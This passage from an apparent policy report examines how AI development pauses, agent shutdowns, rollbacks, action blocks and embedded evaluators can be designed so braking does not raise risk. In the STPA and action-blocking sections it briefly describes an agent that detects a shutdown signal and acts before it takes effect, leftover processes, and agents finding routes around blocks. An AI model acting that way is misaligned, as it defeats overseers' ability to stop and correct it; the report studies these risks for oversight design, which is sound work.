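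Temporary bans also often leave rules behind. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban when the experiments resumed. Such rules make a full and sudden catch-up after an AI pause less likely. But the lack of examples is only moderate evidence, because few technologies help improve themselves as AI does, and hardly anyone had a strong commercial reason to break the land speed record.

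Nuclear weapons testing surged both before and after a pause. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend tests from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. American scientists carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. It resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

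| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The two countries averaged 61 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, including the quiet years. That is more than in 1957 but well below the rush of 1958. Whether the burst made up for the pause depends on which year is the baseline, so this crude measure can't show whether the moratorium reduced testing overall.

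The pause also may not have caused the burst of testing that followed, which lasted about two years. The Berlin crisis was at its height when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and both it and the United States might have tested more in 1961 and 1962 anyway. The number of tests is also a poor measure of the risk of nuclear war. The moratorium may have had a lasting benefit, because talks on a test ban began on the day it started, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. That agreement has lasted for decades.

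### Which effects last?

Of the harms in the three phases, only the rush before a pause has the timing of an inverse response, because it comes before the benefit. A lost lead and a rapid catch-up come later, so they would not show up in early data. A temporary increase in danger can still raise total risk, because a catastrophe during that time would be permanent.

| Effect | Transient or lasting? | Evidence |
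|---|---|---|
| Rush before a limit | The hurry is transient, but its models may stay in use throughout the pause | Observed for chips and nuclear tests, not for AI training |
| Stockpiled chips | Transient, as they wear out and newer chips overtake them | Orders before export controls |
| Rivals close the gap | Transient if the leader recovers, lasting if a rival gains a decisive advantage | Models of races |
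| Less time to catch a cheat | Worsens during the pause and ends with it | Gan's model |
| Research moves to less careful places | Probably lasting, since people and laboratories are slow to move back | Argument only |
| Fast catch-up afterwards | Transient, until developers have used up the spare capacity | Gan's model and a few historical analogies |
| Safety knowledge from the pause | Lasting, if it still applies to later models | Assumed in the models |

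## How could oversight be designed so that braking does not raise risk?

Several of the harms described so far came from the way people braked, and better preparation could have reduced them. Knight Capital's staff had no clear plan for disconnecting from the market, and Eisenhower gave American weapons scientists ten weeks to test before the moratorium began. Safer ways of braking exist, but they all have drawbacks, usually that they take more time.

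### Looking for the harm in advance

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries have a method for finding the harmful effects of a control before anyone uses it. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then ask four questions about each control action:

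1. When is it hazardous not to take the action?
2. When is it hazardous to take it?
3. When is it hazardous to take it too early, too late or out of order?
4. When is it hazardous to stop it too soon or keep it up too long?

Finally, analysts work out how each hazard could arise. The person in charge might misjudge the situation or get information late, the command might never reach the system, or the system might respond in an unexpected way. The method is useful for brakes because it makes analysts write down how a stop button could do harm, which is easy to overlook when people think of it as a safety device.

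*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a generic frontier laboratory whose staff use an AI agent to write code. The middle column of the table lists the paper's hazards for the command that kills a running agent. The right-hand column applies the same questions to a development pause, using hazards from earlier sections.

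| The action is hazardous if someone... | Killing a coding agent | Pausing frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't take it | The agent goes on producing harmful output | Companies train past a danger they know about |
| takes it | The agent was working normally | A leader stops alone and a less careful rival passes it |
| mistimes it | The harmful output is already out, or it isn't yet clear that the agent has stopped responding | The best model is already dangerous to keep, or nobody has secured its weights |
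| ends it too soon or too late | None listed | Research restarts before safety work has paid off, or a rival has time to cheat |

The study lists nothing in the bottom row for any of its seven control actions. Leaving it empty makes sense for a command that takes effect instantly, but a pause lasts for some time, and much of the dispute about pausing is over how it ends.

The study also describes several ways that stopping an agent can make things worse. Killing an agent can interrupt a job after it has deleted the old data but before it has written the new data. It can also leave files locked, causing other programs to fail. Processes the agent started may keep running, and an agent that detects the shutdown signal may act quickly before the shutdown takes effect. A false alarm can also make staff slower to stop the agent next time.

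The researchers also used two related methods. One of them, STECA, checks whether an organisation's published plans add up to a complete system of control. Using it, they found that the laboratories' public documents mention a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use without identifying who holds it. The documents name an official who can allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce that use. The companies may have such people internally.

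FRAM is a method for studying how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a failure. In a FRAM analysis, controls could weaken together as staff grant more exceptions and delete monitoring rules that never catch anything. A gap could also open suddenly when a company changes models, because the monitors suit the old one. A rollback is also a change of model, so it could open the same gap.

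This kind of analysis costs little compared with an accident, but it only produces a list of things to check. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, used a language model to draft about 250 scenarios, and deliberately didn't rank them by likelihood or severity. They expect other analysts would produce a different list. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that their STPA framework doesn't yet fully cover self-improving systems or groups of agents, the cases that matter most for a development pause. STPA can show that a brake might cause harm quickly, but someone still has to measure how much and how quickly.

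### Applying the brake gradually

A brake that comes on slowly does less early harm. In the running example, phasing it in with a time constant of three months cuts the peak extra danger from about 0.42 to 0.15 but delays net benefit from 2.4 to 3.8 months. The extra danger before then, added up over time, falls from 0.64 to 0.34, although the brake takes 5.9 months instead of 4.5 to make up for it. Phasing in doesn't change $z$, so even a very gentle brake still raises danger at first.

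Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how fast the problem grows. If the problem feeds on itself, phasing in the brake divides the largest size it can stop by $3p + 1$. This lowers the limit by 15% if the problem doubles every 12 months, 34% if it doubles every four months and 51% if it doubles every two months. The gradual brake therefore has to start between two and three months sooner than the abrupt one. That hardly matters when the deadline is more than four years away, as it is for a problem of size 1 that doubles every 12 months. But if a problem doubles every four months and has already reached a size between 2.1 and 3.2, only the abrupt brake can still stop it.

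OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update over about a day to keep the service stable, a small example of gradual braking that went well. With a development pause, however, a published schedule gives laboratories notice, and they may rush their biggest training runs through before the limits tighten. It's probably better to limit new training runs from the first day and phase in the parts of a pause that would quickly cause harm if imposed all at once, such as withdrawing a service people depend on.

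### Removing the fast harm first

A second option is to remove some of the harm beforehand, which can eliminate the inverse response instead of just shrinking it. In the running example, the harm initially adds 2 units of risk per month and the benefit removes 0.5. Removing three quarters of the harm makes the two rates equal, so risk never rises.

| Share of the fast harm removed | $z$ per month | Highest rise in risk | Risk back at starting level |
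|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | +0.42 | 2.4 months |
| A quarter | 0.75 | +0.24 | 1.7 months |
| Half | 1.67 | +0.08 | 0.9 months |
| Three quarters | No zero | None | Never rises above it |

Removing even half the harm cuts the peak by about four fifths. Unlike phasing in, it also makes the brake stronger against a problem that feeds on itself. If the problem doubles every four months, removing three quarters of the harm raises the largest size the brake can stop from 3.2 to 7.2. The deadline for a problem of size 1 then moves from 6.7 months to 11.4, which leaves time to prepare, although the problem does damage in the meantime.

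The most obvious way to prepare for a development pause is to secure the model weights. A pause keeps the best existing model at the frontier for longer, which makes it more valuable to steal, and a rival that steals it catches up immediately. Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct typical security arrangements from public sources. These arrangements aim to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not the states and sophisticated insiders who are most likely to steal a frontier model. Better security slows researchers down, but that matters less when a laboratory has paused its capability research.

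A company that deploys an AI system can keep a fallback, such as an older model or a human process, ready to take over essential work, so that stopping the main model doesn't leave a hospital or a security team without help. The fallback costs money even when nobody needs it, and it has to be able to handle the load.

The hardest preparation is agreeing on terms with rivals, because the commercial pressure to keep going is enormous. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. As a precedent for cooperation, the paper gives the example of 1987, when American and Soviet inspectors gained access to the other side's missile sites.

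In Gan's version of an agreement between countries, both sides stop advancing capabilities but continue safety research. Neither would fall behind a rival that kept advancing, which would remove much of the harm of losing a lead, but only if each side can detect cheating in time. Negotiations could also take too long if the danger is growing fast. A company can secure its model weights and arrange fallbacks without anyone's permission, so it makes sense to start with those measures.

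### Blocking what people can't undo

Stopping a system completely also stops its useful work. Its operator could instead leave it running but queue irreversible actions, such as sending money, deleting data, releasing code or granting permissions, until a person or a trusted check approves them. The system could still read, plan and write drafts.

Blocking irreversible actions brings the safety benefit sooner, because the block takes effect as soon as someone switches it on. In the two-effect model, risk never rises if the same benefit arrives four times faster. The block also does less harm than a full stop because most of the work continues. If it holds back a whole job before the first destructive step, it avoids leaving the job half finished.

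The number of irreversible actions a system can take before anyone corrects it is roughly the rate at which it takes them times the delay in correcting it. In the laboratory described by Carlucci and colleagues, a person reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. An agent that took two irreversible actions a minute could take 60 more in that time. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that when an agent works faster than its overseers can respond, the system should slow it down or hold its outputs until they catch up.

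There seems to be no published evidence yet that blocking irreversible actions until a person approves them lowers risk in real use. Reviewers may approve requests without reading them, and a queue without enough reviewers could grow like the one at Waymo. Some delayed actions are urgent, such as installing a security fix. It can also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Reading a secret file changes nothing on the computer, but the disclosure can't be undone. A capable agent might also find a way to act that the block doesn't cover. Blocking irreversible actions is probably best as a quick first response that gives people time to decide whether to stop the system altogether.

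### Rehearsing a rollback

Knight's failed fix shows why people should practise a rollback before they need one. Carlucci and colleagues go further and say that an AI system shouldn't continue safety-relevant work while its operators can't safely roll it back.

A company could rehearse a rollback by sending a small, random share of its users to the previous model after each release. The staff would learn whether the old model works with the new prompts and tools, whether the current filters still protect it, and whether cancelled permissions stop working. They could also estimate, before an emergency, the numbers in the break-even formula for rollbacks. Because the company chooses the users at random, the rest would serve as a comparison group.

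Small rehearsals can find broken connections but not rare harms. Suppose the old model would cause four harmful incidents a day if everyone used it. With 1% of users, it would cause one about every 25 days, so the company would need months of data to compare the two versions. The users in the rehearsal also get a model with older faults, and someone has to maintain it. For most companies this still seems worthwhile, since a full rollback would expose everyone to the same faults at once.

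### Learning first, then replaying

For a development pause, Gan proposes a policy called *learn-then-replay*, which uses the pause for safety research and prevents a rush at the end. It has two stages:

1. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance its best model.
2. It then develops new models at exactly the pace it would have followed without the pause, so that every milestone comes a year late.

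In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during the year. Half of the original amount is an eighth of the new amount, so the laboratory can repeat its old development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research, so the overhang that could have allowed a rapid catch-up supports more safety work instead.

Gan designed the policy to keep the monthly hazard from exceeding about 0.049 and to delay no milestone by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times that hazard limit. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to it, so the work would take at least about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet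 both requirements.

Learn-then-replay needs safety research to be 69% as productive as assumed, because the laboratory also has to develop the models and each new step carries its own hazard. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the scenario's full-speed case. At the full assumed productivity, it is 2%. The hazard still doubles on the day development resumes, because the hazard from new steps returns, and it rises to its limit by the last milestone.

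Under this plan, customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose all of the first two years' services and 13% of the value of five years' services. The five-year loss looks small because full service eventually returns with far more computing power. Customers lose less under a version that limits the learning period to 7.5 months and then splits computing power between development (21%), safety research (40%) and customers (39%). They lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services and about half the value of two years' services. This version also leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but it stays within the hazard limit only if safety research is at least as productive as assumed.

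The full version doesn't look commercially realistic. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy chips, but the model assumes that its computing power keeps doubling every six months. If its computing power stood still, repeating the old path would take the usual 50%. That alone wouldn't ruin the policy, since it raises the productivity the policy needs by about 13% in a version of the model with only state hazard. The assumption that early lessons still protect much stronger models matters more. If half of that knowledge fades, learn-then-replay fails unless safety research is more productive than assumed.

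The cheaper version is closer to something a government could require. Its central idea, that a laboratory should restart at its old pace and use the spare capacity for safety, would also be useful after other kinds of pause.

### A speed limit or a pause?

A regulator could also limit how fast companies advance instead of stopping them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a company that knows more than the regulator about its technology and cares less about the harm. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

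One proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period, leaves it free to go slower, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. It sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than a speed limit, whatever the company might learn privately and for a wide range of motives. The company is keener to go ahead than the regulator, so if it holds back anyway, it has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile. A tax that discouraged the company from reaching the limit would also slow it down when the news was good. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.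 That matters if companies make plans in the hope that a rule won't last.

The proof assumes that the technology can never go back to a lower level, which rules out rollbacks. It also assumes that there is only one company, so it doesn't cover what to do when a rival ignores the limit. But it does show that a pause is a speed limit of zero, so a cap can combine the two by staying flat for a year and then rising.

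People who favour a slowdown over a pause argued in 2026 that a pause is hard to time, that nobody would know when to end it, and that alignment research may need more advanced models. Some would take five to ten years to make as much progress as was made in 2025, which would also give workers and governments time to adapt. Supporters of a pause reply that the right speed is just as hard to choose, and that a company that doesn't know when it's safe to restart doesn't know whether it's safe to continue either. They also argue that a pause is simpler to enforce, and that development can resume slowly if researchers need stronger models. A compromise would be to develop AI in steps, stopping at each level until scientists understand the current models.

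State hazard, unlike step hazard, builds up over time, so the timing of a pause matters. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a laboratory passes through three levels of capability with state hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 a month. A 12-month pause adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard at the lowest level and 0.72 at the highest. A slowdown that spreads the 12 months evenly over the three levels adds 0.36. For the slowdown to be worth the extra hazard, researchers would have to learn considerably more from it than from an early pause. They might, because they would get to study stronger models.

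Gan compares slowing development with pausing it in ten versions of the scenario, each with different assumptions about safety research. Compute floors, which slow development and move computing power into safety research, lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moves research computing power into safety lowers it by 21 to 68 points. Rules that add most of their delay late are less reliable. The effect of a risk ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of a lag on research models from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. So whether laboratories move computing power into safety research early seems to matter more than whether they slow down or pause.

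### Putting evaluators inside the company

All these designs work better if overseers find problems sooner. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it, and much of the risk depends on procedures that outsiders can't test, such as the company's monitoring, which may not cover every use of the model.

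Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see problems as they develop. Anthropic's arrangement is the most open so far. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and office space. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication.

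OpenAI followed a month later with a more limited scheme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's assessors. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out terms under which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. Their access is limited, but they may explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

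OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the scheme falls short of the promise. A six-week pilot can still find a serious flaw, but its results soon go out of date when the system is changing fast, so it can't provide the steady readings that a feedback loop needs.

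More access can also mean that the public learns less of what evaluators see. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined the companies' best internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment were much heavier, but METR kept the right to disclose the fact of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

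Seeing a problem earlier helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose a danger doubles every four months, and overseers take six weeks to find a problem and another six weeks to decide what to do. The danger grows by about 61% in that time. If embedded evaluators found the problem immediately, the danger would still grow by about 27% in the six weeks before a decision.

Shortly before the Anthropic scheme began, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has only as much authority over the company as Anthropic allows. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. The criticism about authority is right, but it is a reason to give the scheme more powers rather than abandon it. A company could decide in advance which findings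 trigger which brake, who must apply it, and within how many days. A law could then stop the company from changing those rules when a finding is inconvenient.
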